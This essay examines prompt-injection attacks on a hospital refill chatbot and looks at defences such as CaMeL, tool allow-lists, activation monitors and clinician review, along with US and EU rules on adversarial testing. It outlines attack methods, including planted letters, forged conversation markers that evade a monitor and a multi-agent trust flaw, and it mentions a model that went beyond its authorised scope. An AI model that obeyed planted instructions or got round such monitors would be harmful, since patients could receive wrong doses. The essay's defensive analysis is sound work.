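*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes an agent's task performance with CaMeL as comparable to its performance without it, which now looks too favorable. *SecureClaw* (2026) may not have adapted CaMeL as well as possible, because it presents a rival system, which completed 59 of the 97 tasks. But Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, also measured a large loss of performance with CaMeL, and one of them, Ilia Shumailov, helped create it.

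Much of the loss comes from CaMeL having to plan before it sees any data. If the medication list contains two blood pressure tablets, an ordinary agent can notice this and ask which one the patient means, but CaMeL's program must already include a step for that case. Stronger models write better programs, and the loss was only 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested.

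Policies can also block legitimate actions, but leaving them out is risky. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report that without policy checks, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model.

The average fall from 12.9% to 0.2% also covers large differences between models. Attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 36.1% of the time without CaMeL and 0.5% with it. None of the 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded even without CaMeL, so for that model the test showed CaMeL's downside but no benefit. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that an attack designed for GPT-5.5 might still work.

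A general office assistant that completed only 30% of its tasks would be useless. The refill assistant handles far fewer kinds of task, so the hospital could write and test most of the assistant's plans in advance and lose much less usefulness.

### What a redesign achieved in healthcare

Kearns's redesign used some of the same principles as CaMeL. It divided the report-writing among several agents and gave each one a list of permitted tools. He ran 200 attacks on both versions, through free-text fields and retrieved X-ray records.

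| Attacker's goal | Attempts on each version | Successes, original | Successes, redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis through a free-text field | 30 | 23 | 22 |
| Change the diagnosis through a retrieved record | 50 | 24 | 10 |
| Disclose data or hidden instructions | 70 | 9 | 3 |
| Misuse a tool | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Replace the report's content | 25 | 10 | 0 |

Overall, the attack success rate fell from 42% to 25% for free-text fields and from 31% to 10% for retrieved records. For the three goals in the table that don't involve the diagnosis, it fell from 21.7% to 2.5%. In six of the seven cases where the redesign stopped the misuse of a tool, the model was still fooled into attempting the call the attacker wanted, but the list of permitted tools blocked it.

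Of the 35 attacks that still succeeded, 32 changed the diagnosis, which the model could do without any extra powers. The application already runs Covid-Net, a separate image-analysis program that estimates the probability of Covid-19 from the X-ray. Kearns suggests, but hasn't tested, using ordinary code to copy that number into the finished report, where injected text couldn't change it, and to flag any sentence that contradicts it. The hospital's program could protect doses in the same way by copying them from the medication list.

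The redesign also raised the share of accurate reports from 72.5% to 86.5%, so in this case security didn't reduce usefulness. It increased the cost per report by at most 20% for four of the five models, and the typical report took between 5 and 72 seconds longer. Kearns judged the attacks himself, knowing which version he was scoring. He also didn't adapt them to the new design, so a determined attacker would probably do better against it.

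### Filters and monitors

Kearns's redesign included an input filter that compared text with known injection phrases. It rejected only two of the 20 free-text attacks, both of which used stock phrases about overriding instructions. It missed attacks written as doctors' notes and attacks that split up suspicious words, but it rejected no legitimate report requests. Of the 43 attacks that worked on the original but not on the redesign, the filter could have stopped at most six.

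Other detectors examine the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. *What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) cites one that missed 1.4% of injections and raised false alarms on 0.5% of clean inputs. Willison argues that even 99% detection is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. Earlier tests showed that attackers who adapt to a detector can often get past it.

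A detector like this could still be useful for raising alarms. The medication assistant in the earlier example receives about a million messages a year, of which about 1,000 are attacks. At the published rates, the detector would catch 986 attacks and raise about 5,000 false alarms. A member of staff could probably check the resulting alarms, since there would be roughly 16 a day, two or three of them real. But the hospital shouldn't rely on the detector to keep a wrong dose out of the queue.

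Hauke and colleagues tested a monitor whose warnings people can read. A second model, called a verbaliser, translates the medical model's activations into plain English. A third model checks this translation for signs of manipulation. It doesn't receive the original input, so an instruction planted there can't reach it directly.

The researchers used 50 hospital discharge summaries and asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model, either to summarise the patient's conditions or to recommend a blood pressure drug. In one attack, they hid an instruction to leave out diagnoses and sound reassuring. In the other, they hid an instruction to favour nifedipine and aspirin without appearing biased. They disguised each instruction either as a hospital style guide or as a command from the system, using forged versions of the markers that separate parts of a conversation.

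| Summaries that the monitor flagged, out of 50 | From the translated activations | From the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden diagnosis, style guide | 49 | 2 |
| Hidden diagnosis, forged command | 45 | 1 |
| Promoted drug, style guide | 39 | 12 |
| Promoted drug, forged command | 7 | 0 |
| No attack, conditions task | 1 | 0 |
| No attack, drug task | 1 | 2 |

The monitor was very good at detecting hidden diagnoses, which leave almost no trace in the answer for an output filter to find. Two physicians who read a sample of the answers flagged almost none of the summaries that left out a diagnosis. They hadn't seen the original records, though, and a doctor who knew the patient might notice that her kidney cancer was missing.

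The forged command that promoted a drug is more worrying because it made the model recommend nifedipine in all 50 cases, and the monitor caught only seven (14%). On a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, the monitor flagged six of 50 such attacks and also six of 50 clean inputs, so it provided no useful warning. At that 12% false alarm rate, the medication assistant's monitor would raise about 120,000 false alarms a year. On Gemma, it raised only one false alarm in 50 clean inputs, but with so few inputs the true rate could be as high as about 11%.

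The monitor needs access to activations, which a hospital that uses a commercial model over the internet usually won't have, and it has to translate them for every token of the answer. The third model's instructions described the general kinds of attack in the test, so it might do worse on a new kind. Hauke and colleagues haven't yet tried attacks designed to evade the monitor.

### Is a clinician in the loop enough?

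Many proposals for medical AI rely on a clinician to catch what the software misses. But people tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they have evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

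| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The earlier calculation assumed that nurses catch 90% of successful attacks on the medication assistant. If they caught only 45.5%, about 27 of the 50 successful attacks each year would get through instead of five, and the expected harm would rise from $100,000 to about $545,000. The lower rate is probably too pessimistic for refills, since comparing a dose with a list is easier than reading a mammogram, but it may be about right for attacks that give a false clinical reason to change the dose.

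A second review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports a simulated study in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were with no advice. Junior staff and non-specialists were more likely to accept wrong suggestions, and people deferred more when a suggestion was hard to check. Showing the AI's reasons didn't reliably help and sometimes increased trust in wrong answers. An attacker who plants a plausible explanation along with a false dose may therefore make a nurse less careful.

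Neither the mammogram study nor the simulated one tested a language model in real care. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* did give physicians diagnoses from language models. The diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased output greatly reduced the benefit.

The best counter-evidence is a randomised trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. It found no detectable difference between notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help and notes by those who didn't, which suggests that the physicians weren't simply copying it. But nobody in the trial was trying to deceive them, so it doesn't show how many would have noticed a false dose from the chatbot.

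A nurse should still approve refills, but the hospital has to make sure she actually checks them. It can display the clinician's original order beside each proposed refill and mark any text that came from outside. It should also ask for her approval only when it matters. Willison warns that people who are constantly asked for approval start saying yes to everything. To find out how many errors she catches, the hospital could occasionally add a false proposal to the queue, with a safeguard that stops it from reaching a pharmacy. It should tell the nurses about this beforehand.

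### Advice that a patient simply believes

Controls on tools cannot prevent harm that comes from the reply itself. For example, the planted letter could make the assistant tell the patient that swollen ankles are harmless, or that she should take two of the tablets she already has. The assistant would do this without calling a tool or breaking any rule about refills. CaMeL would let the same false summary through in step 6 of its plan, because she asked to see the summary.

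This is the hardest kind of harm to prevent, and no nurse is there to catch it at nine on a Sunday evening. Bean and colleagues' trial also showed that ordinary users are poor at filtering out a chatbot's wrong suggestions.

The hospital can reduce the risk by limiting what the assistant may say. When a patient asks about her dose, software can display the instructions from her prescription without using the model. The assistant can quote her cardiologist and label the source, instead of restating the advice in the hospital's voice. When a message mentions a new symptom, the software can show a fixed notice with the duty nurse's number. These measures make the assistant less flexible, and none covers every question a patient might ask. If the hospital can't accept the remaining risk, it should limit the assistant to refills and leave medical questions to people.

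### After release

Some attacks will succeed anyway, so the hospital needs to be able to find out what happened and stop the attack. Suppose a nurse notices a proposal for twice the usual dose.

To find the cause, the hospital needs to log every live request in the same detail as its tests, along with what each filter and rule decided and who approved the result. The model's own explanation can't replace this log, because it may be made up. Each control needs its own record. In Kearns's study, he couldn't say what had stopped 31 of the 43 attacks that the redesign prevented, partly because one control didn't log its decisions. The logs will contain medical details, so the hospital must also restrict who can read them and decide when to delete them.

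In this case, the log records that the orchestrator fetched a letter containing a hidden instruction. The hospital can then search for every other request that used that letter, or another letter from the same sender, and phone the affected patients.

Staff need a simple way to report strange output, with the log of the request attached, and outsiders need a way to report problems too. Mindgard says that when it reported a problem with Doctronic's chatbot, the support desk closed the report twice. A security team might not have done so. The hospital should also report problems to its supplier, since other hospitals may be receiving the same letters.

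Rollback means returning the application to an earlier version that worked safely. It is easier if the hospital keeps each version of the model, prompts and tool settings together. Rollback works well when an update caused the problem, but it won't help if the cause is a planted letter, because the old version will read the same letter. In that case, the hospital has to remove the letter from the search index, clear any summary of it from the assistant's memory, and correct the patient's record. Meanwhile, one switch should turn off the refill tool and send all requests directly to the nurses, who should practise working this way in advance.

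### Testing a boundary

Adversarial testing can show more about the refill tool's rules than about the model. The hospital has to guess which texts might fool the model, and 3,000 failed attempts only suggest a success rate below 0.1%. To test the rules, it can replace the model with a short program that sends the refill tool every command an attacker might want. With 2,000 drugs, five doses of each and 20 invented patients, a computer can try all 200,000 commands in an afternoon. The tool should accept only those that match the patient's medication list. If it does, the other commands would fail no matter which letter led the model to send them.

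Even an engineer who has read the code can use attacks to check that the hospital installed the rule correctly and that nothing can bypass it. When an attack succeeds, the cause is usually a specific mistake that programmers can fix.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found such a mistake in systems where several agents work together. In one experiment, they planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. CaMeL protected each agent separately, but the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as trusted, so it followed the planted instruction and also emailed the data to an outside address. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in their benchmark worked this way. After they changed the software so that agents pass untrusted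 text through a separate channel, none of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded.

Boundaries can also have flaws that are very hard to find by attacking them. Garby and colleagues describe one in CaMeL's tags. Suppose a program sets a marker to "positive", changes it to "negative" if a patient's test was negative, and sends an email if the marker is still "positive". When the test is positive, the program skips the change, so the marker never gets a tag showing that it depends on private data, and the email goes out. An attacker who controls only a letter can't write this program, but the privileged model might write something similar by accident.

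Garby and colleagues built a system to close such gaps and used software to check a mathematical proof that its tags work. Two of 1,296 attacks on it still succeeded, because the agent's plan had marked untrusted data as trusted. In the case they describe, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. A hospital that told its assistant to do whatever the cardiologist's letter says would have the same problem, and even a perfect record of where the letter came from wouldn't show which of its instructions were genuine.

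## Should adversarial testing be required before release?

As of December 2026, US law doesn't clearly require adversarial testing of a medical chatbot before patients use it, and the closest EU rules don't yet apply to hospital software. A hospital that limits its assistant's tools and then spends a month attacking it therefore does so mostly by choice. Lee and colleagues, whose attacks led chatbots to recommend thalidomide in pregnancy, want regulators to make such testing mandatory.

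### What US law requires

Congress added section 524B (*Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022. It covers "cyber devices", meaning medical devices that include software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A company that asks the FDA to authorise one must submit a list of the device's software components and a plan for dealing with weaknesses that emerge after sale. It must also issue patches and maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" of security.

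The section doesn't name any test, but it lets the government add requirements by regulation, so officials could make adversarial testing compulsory for these devices without a new act of Congress.

For now, the detailed recommendations on testing are in guidance. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, recommends that manufacturers submit the results of several kinds of security test, including penetration tests and tests with misuse and unexpected inputs. A penetration test report should give the testers' expertise and independence, the scope, the duration, the methods and the findings. If an outside firm did the testing, the manufacturer should submit the firm's original report and explain any weakness it has decided not to fix.

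The guidance also distinguishes accidental failures from deliberate attacks. A manufacturer may reasonably leave an ordinary bug unfixed if it rarely matters, but a weakness that someone can exploit may need fixing no matter how rarely patients would trigger it by chance.

The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the statute. Ignoring the guidance is still risky. The Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC), a public-private partnership that includes the FDA, warns that applications may be delayed or rejected when manufacturers haven't dealt adequately with cybersecurity.

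The FDA guidance transcribed by the consultancy Innolitics in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) applies its security objectives to devices containing AI, but one of its examples fits language models badly. It lists an algorithm change that leaves the architecture, software structure and connectivity alone as unlikely to affect cybersecurity. Replacing one language model with another could match that description, yet models differ greatly in how often prompt injection succeeds against them, and Anthropic has reported a newer model that resisted injection less well than the one before it. A manufacturer who took the example literally could switch models without repeating the adversarial tests.

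### Software that escapes the device rules

Section 524B applies only to devices, and since 2016 some medical software hasn't counted as a device. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the four conditions Congress set for exempting software that supports clinical decisions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must offer its recommendations to a health professional. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes the fourth condition, that the software must let the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

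The FDA revised its reading of these conditions on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Lawyers differ on how much the January revision changed. In *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), McDermott Will & Schulte expects it to let more products reach the market without FDA review, while Cooley calls the updates incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA sought no public comment beforehand, which is unusual for changes of this size. They add that the commissioner presented the revision as a way to promote AI innovation, although the guidance issued that day doesn't specifically mention AI.

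The refill assistant sends proposals to a nurse and answers patients. The proposal function might be excluded from the device rules if the nurse can see the original order and the reason for each proposal. The replies can't qualify for this exclusion because patients aren't health professionals. The FDA confirms that its policies still apply to patient software that meets the definition of a device. Whether a chatbot that explains refills meets that definition depends largely on what the hospital or supplier intends it to do.

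The fourth condition is somewhat circular. Congress excluded this software partly because a clinician can check it, but an attacker who plants a false medical reason in the record corrupts the information she would use for the check. The mammogram experiment showed how often professionals follow a wrong suggestion even without an attacker. A product can therefore avoid the FDA's recommended penetration test by relying on a clinician whom attackers will try to deceive.

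### The hospital's own duties

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the law that most directly covers American hospitals. Its Security Rule requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to protect electronic health records. They must analyse their risks and periodically evaluate their safeguards, but the current rule doesn't require a penetration test.

The US health department, HHS, proposed a stricter version in January 2025, in *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information*. Among many other changes, it would require a penetration test at least once a year. The proposal concerns the security of records in general, so a conventional penetration test might still miss the white type in the cardiologist's letter.

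The change is at least some way off. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that HHS has moved its target for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and now lists the rule under long-term actions. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers, says agencies use this label for rules they don't expect to act on within 12 months. The existing rule remains in force in the meantime, according to HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM*.

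### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act explicitly requires adversarial testing, but the duty falls on the companies that develop the most capable models. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce large-scale risks. A developer could do this well without checking whether its model copies a false dose from a letter.

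Article 15 is more relevant to the hospital's problem because it requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must address data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Article 9 also requires providers to test high-risk systems before release. Neither article requires a red team to do this testing. A provider could hardly show that its system resists attack without attacking it, but the articles don't specify how thorough those attacks must be.

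Under the Act, AI systems that mark exams, decide admissions, place pupils at a level or watch for cheating in tests are high-risk, though a tutor that only explains algebra may not be. AI in a medical device is high-risk if medical-device law requires an outside body to assess the product. The Act separately lists software for emergency patient triage as high-risk.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. These duties include adversarial robustness, so Lee and colleagues overstated the gap when they wrote in 2025 that European rules lack requirements for it. But nobody can yet hold the supplier of a hospital chatbot to the Act's requirement.

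### Nobody has to test the finished application

American states have also concentrated on the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A planted letter that doubles one patient's insulin dose would fall far below that threshold. Illinois SB 315 likewise addresses frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models.

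These laws cover the company that knows the most about the model but the least about how a hospital uses it. The hospital or its software vendor chooses the records, tools, instructions and filters, and the earlier tests showed that these choices can make the finished application much safer or more dangerous than the model alone.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Adversarial testing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
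| Section 524B | Companies seeking authorisation for cyber devices | No test named | In force |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Device manufacturers | Penetration testing recommended | Not binding |
| Proposed HIPAA update | Hospitals, insurers and their contractors | Yearly penetration test | Target of July 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable models | Required for the model | In force |
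| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Resistance to attack required, method left open | December 2027 or August 2028 |

The EU rules will narrow this gap when they take effect. Under the AI Act, a hospital that builds a system and uses it under its own name counts as the provider, so it would take on the provider's duties if the system is high-risk. In the US, an assistant that a hospital assembles for its own patients may never reach the FDA. Utah filled the gap for Doctronic with a contract, but the contract's cybersecurity clause didn't mention prompt injection.

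### Excluding the model instead

A regulator can also avoid the question of how much testing is enough by keeping language models out of certain decisions. The European Commission proposed this for medicine factories in draft Annex 22 to the EU's manufacturing rules, which it published for consultation in July 2025. In critical applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft would allow only AI models that no longer learn and that always give the same output for the same input. The draft says language models should not be used in these applications, but a factory could use them for less critical work if a qualified person is responsible for the output.

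A rule on whether a language model may decide which batches a factory sells is much easier to enforce than a limit on the attack success rate. An inspector can check compliance by looking at how the factory works, and new attack prompts cannot make that finding out of date.

Security isn't the draft's main reason for excluding these models, though. A model that always gives the same output for the same input is easier to validate, but a planted sentence that causes a wrong output once will cause it every time. Keeping language models out of the decision is what protects the factory from injected text.

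A factory loses fairly little by excluding language models, because conventional software can already weigh tablets and compare measurements. A hospital would lose more, since its assistant is useful largely for reading worried messages and specialists' letters. The hospital can still exclude the model from particular steps. A rule that no language model may set a dose or send a prescription would leave the refill assistant as useful as before, because its program copies the dose from a clinician's order. That rule doesn't cover the advice that patients read, so the regulator must either ban that function or rely on imperfect tests.

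### Why a vendor might not test voluntarily

Without a legal requirement, a vendor may skip testing that would prevent more harm than it costs, because the vendor pays for the test and patients suffer most of the harm. Suppose testing and repairs cost $40,000 and would prevent 60% of the $100,000 in yearly harm from attacks on the medication assistant. The testing is worth doing, since it prevents $60,000 of harm in the first year. But if injured patients recover only a tenth of their losses from the vendor, the vendor spends $40,000 to save $6,000 that year.

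Making vendors fully liable would correct this in theory. Doctronic's original terms, which capped damages, show how a company can try to limit its liability. Even without a cap, a patient who received a wrong dose may never find out that someone caused it on purpose, and she can't easily sue over a planted letter she has never seen. When attacks resemble ordinary mistakes, there is good reason to require precautions in advance.

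Finding a weakness before release also costs less than finding it afterwards. Testers who find it only have to stop the release and repair the program, whereas a hospital that finds it six months later must also trace the affected patients. Automated attacks are cheap. Experts cost far more, but a few days of a pharmacist's time still costs less than one serious injury.

Buyers can't easily do adversarial testing themselves. A hospital trying out a chatbot sees polite, sensible answers whether or not the product is secure, and a sales demonstration would not reveal the large differences between models that Gray Swan measured. A vendor who spends money on security therefore risks losing customers to a cheaper rival whose product looks the same.

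Testing by every buyer would be wasteful. If 200 hospitals buy the same assistant and each spends $40,000 on adversarial testing, they spend $8 million, largely to find the same weaknesses. If the vendor instead pays $200,000 for a thorough test and each hospital spends $5,000 checking its own records and connections, the total is $1.2 million. This would work only if the vendor shared its results, which a law could require.

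Test results can also change what a company releases, even when a commercial launch is already planned. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

This case supports testing more strongly than it supports a mandate. The reported decision was OpenAI's own, after months of incidents that had brought it intense public scrutiny. A small vendor with one product and no press attention has less to lose from releasing it and perhaps more to lose from a delay. The case suggests that a company that looks seriously for problems may act on them, but a company that tests only because the law requires it might look less seriously.

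### Would a mandate create false confidence?

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, raises a version of this worry. Its subtitle asks whether the practice is a "silver bullet or security theater", the latter meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. The paper compared real examples of red-teaming and found that they differed in their purpose, what the testers attacked, who did the work, what resources they had, and what happened to the results. Feffer and colleagues think red-teaming can be valuable but object to treating it as a remedy for every risk of generative AI.

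A law that required only "adversarial testing", without specifying what kind, would let a vendor run 50 old attacks that its model's developer has already trained against, find nothing and advertise the product as tested. A hospital that believed the advertisement might then remove the nurse's review, leaving its patients less safe than if nobody had tested the product. Even when a vendor tests honestly, finding nothing is weak evidence that the product will resist new kinds of attack.

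The law could reduce this danger by requiring disclosure instead of a pass mark. The FDA's list of what a penetration test report should contain is a good start. For a language model, the report should also state the exact version tested, how many different attacks were tried, how many times they were repeated, whether the attackers adapted to the defences, and what counted as success. A buyer could then see that a test of 50 fixed attacks in one afternoon offers little reassurance. The law could also forbid vendors from describing a product as certified secure.

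Testers don't yet agree on a method, even for ordinary medical devices. MDIC's *Validating Medical Device Cybersecurity Through Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a "fragmented landscape of vendor-specific approaches", which MDIC hopes to replace with a shared one. Regulators could wait until testers agree on a method for language models before writing a detailed rule, but they could already require vendors to report what testing they did. Comparing those reports would probably help testers agree sooner.

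### Cost, and patients who have to wait

Health organisations have already resisted stricter security rules. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports that more than 100 of them asked HHS in December 2025 to withdraw the HIPAA proposal, partly because of the burden of complying. HHS received nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. The security company Coalfire reports in *The HIPAA Security Rule Update Is Delayed to July 2027* that HHS itself estimated the cost at about $9 billion in the first year and roughly $6 billion in each of the next four, or $33 billion in total.

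That estimate covers the entire proposal across the US health system, so it shows very little about the cost of testing a chatbot by attacking it. It does show why a broad security rule can stall for years. A rule limited to the riskiest applications would have fewer opponents and a better chance of becoming law.

The cost of required testing would weigh most on small vendors. A $40,000 test would take 4% of annual revenue from a company that earns $1 million but 0.04% from one that earns $100 million, so a mandate could drive out small vendors and leave hospitals with fewer products to choose from. One answer is to scale the requirement with risk, as the FDA does when it expects more documentation for devices with greater cybersecurity risk. A simple, unconnected thermometer needs few security controls, but the same thermometer needs many more if a machine relies on its readings to keep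 a patient safe.

For language models, the duty to test could depend on what the application can read and do. A simple symptom chatbot would need a light test, and the refill assistant would need a full one. A small vendor could then reduce its costs by limiting what its product can read and do, which would also make patients safer.

Delaying release could also lead to deaths. *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026), an opinion article in The Next Web, reports that about half of people with chronic conditions don't take their medicines as prescribed, and links this to around 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US. It also cites an estimate by Doctronic's co-founder, Matt Pavelle, that renewal problems account for about 30% of these lapses.

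Taken at face value, these figures imply that failed renewals lead to 37,500 deaths a year. The medication assistant's 100,000 users are about one in 3,400 Americans, so their share would be about 11 deaths a year. If the assistant prevented a tenth of those, delaying its release by a month would result in about 0.09 additional deaths, and delaying it by a year would result in about one.

Every step in that calculation except perhaps the last favors the assistant. The 30% figure comes from a man who sells automated renewals, and a missed renewal of an acne cream is much less likely to kill someone than a missed dose of a blood thinner. But people who use a refill service probably take more medicines than the average American. The result is still large enough to rule out a year-long regulatory review of a test report, but it is a weak argument against a month of testing.

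Patients could get most of the benefit even sooner. The hospital could release the assistant with a nurse approving every refill and fixed notices in place of medical advice, while testers attack a separate copy. A law could allow this limited release and require a full test only before the hospital reduces the nurse's review or lets the model advise patients freely. Some risk would remain, since nurses sometimes miss mistakes.

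### Testers who profit from the rule

Companies that sell tests have an interest in making them compulsory. Blue Goat Cyber (2026), which sells penetration tests to device makers, describes penetration testing as one of ten "required" activities under the FDA's February guidance, although the guidance only recommends them. Elsewhere on the same page, the company uses the word "recommends". A manufacturer who reads only the first description might buy a test believing the law requires it.

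A tester's financial interest, as with Mindgard, matters less for published examples than for broader claims, such as that a danger is widespread or that only one company's method can find it. Regulators should therefore not let testing firms write the rule, and should require them to describe successful attacks in enough detail for others to repeat them.

A mandate may also reward lenient testing, because many vendors who must buy a test will prefer the firm that finds the fewest weaknesses. A regulator could check for leniency by giving testing firms a copy of an application with known weaknesses and publishing how many each firm finds. The application's buyer or the regulator could also choose the tester, while the vendor pays.

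### One certificate, repeated tests or an outside audit

A law that required testing would also have to say when to test and who should do it.

| | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| One test before release | Weaknesses in the first version | Later changes and newly invented attacks |
| A new test after each change | Weaknesses that come with a new model, tool or source of documents | New attacks on a product that hasn't changed |
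| An independent audit | Weak tests and selective reporting | Whatever the auditor lacks the time or access to find |

A single certificate suits something that rarely changes, such as a bridge, better than it suits a chatbot, because it covers only the version that was tested. If a vendor changes its product every month without retesting it, the hospital will be using the twelfth untested version by the end of the first year.

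Requiring a full retest after every change would be excessive, because developers may edit a system prompt several times a week. They could instead rerun a saved set of attacks automatically after each edit, and bring back human testers only when the application gets a new model, a new tool or a new source of documents. The AI Act similarly requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", though vendors and regulators may disagree about whether a new model qualifies. A new model should qualify, because it can change how the application responds to every attack.

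An unchanged product also needs retesting, because attackers find new methods. The FDA suggests testing regularly after release, "e.g., annually", at a frequency that matches the risk. For the refill assistant, a year is probably too long to wait if attackers start sharing a new method that works against its model, so a serious incident elsewhere should also trigger a test.

The FDA accepts testers who work for the manufacturer if they are sufficiently independent of the developers, and says that some cases may need an outside firm. Under the AI Act, an outside body will assess medical devices that count as high-risk, but the supplier of an exam-marking system will generally be able to assess its own product. That seems too lenient for a system that pupils have an incentive to attack, especially when a school cannot repeat the supplier's tests.

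The Next Web argues that people whose job is safety should judge an AI prescriber, and it prefers the FDA to a Utah office whose duties include encouraging AI. The point about incentives is sound, but the FDA has so far stayed out of the Utah case and its commissioner also talks about promoting innovation, so giving it the decision wouldn't guarantee a stricter test. Having an auditor with access to the system, a duty to publish and no stake in the launch matters more than which agency appoints it.

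The best rule would therefore be narrow, requiring adversarial testing only for applications that read text outsiders can supply and that can affect treatment, private records, students' marks or machines. Vendors would test before release and after important changes, independent auditors would check the riskiest products, and buyers would see the results. The rule should also keep the model out of decisions that ordinary software can make safely, because testers cannot try every text an outsider might supply.

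Hospitals can get part of this without a new law. The Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit that writes standards, has formed a work group of nearly 100 leaders from health systems, insurers and industry. Hughes (2026), in *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks*, reports that the group planned to publish a risk assessment tool and security playbooks by the end of 2026. The group is mainly concerned with threats from the newest models, which differ somewhat from a patient fooling a refill assistant, and its guidance will be voluntary. A hospital can still write the useful parts into its contracts, along with the right to see the full test report, to run its own attacks on a copy of the product and to be told of every model change in advance.
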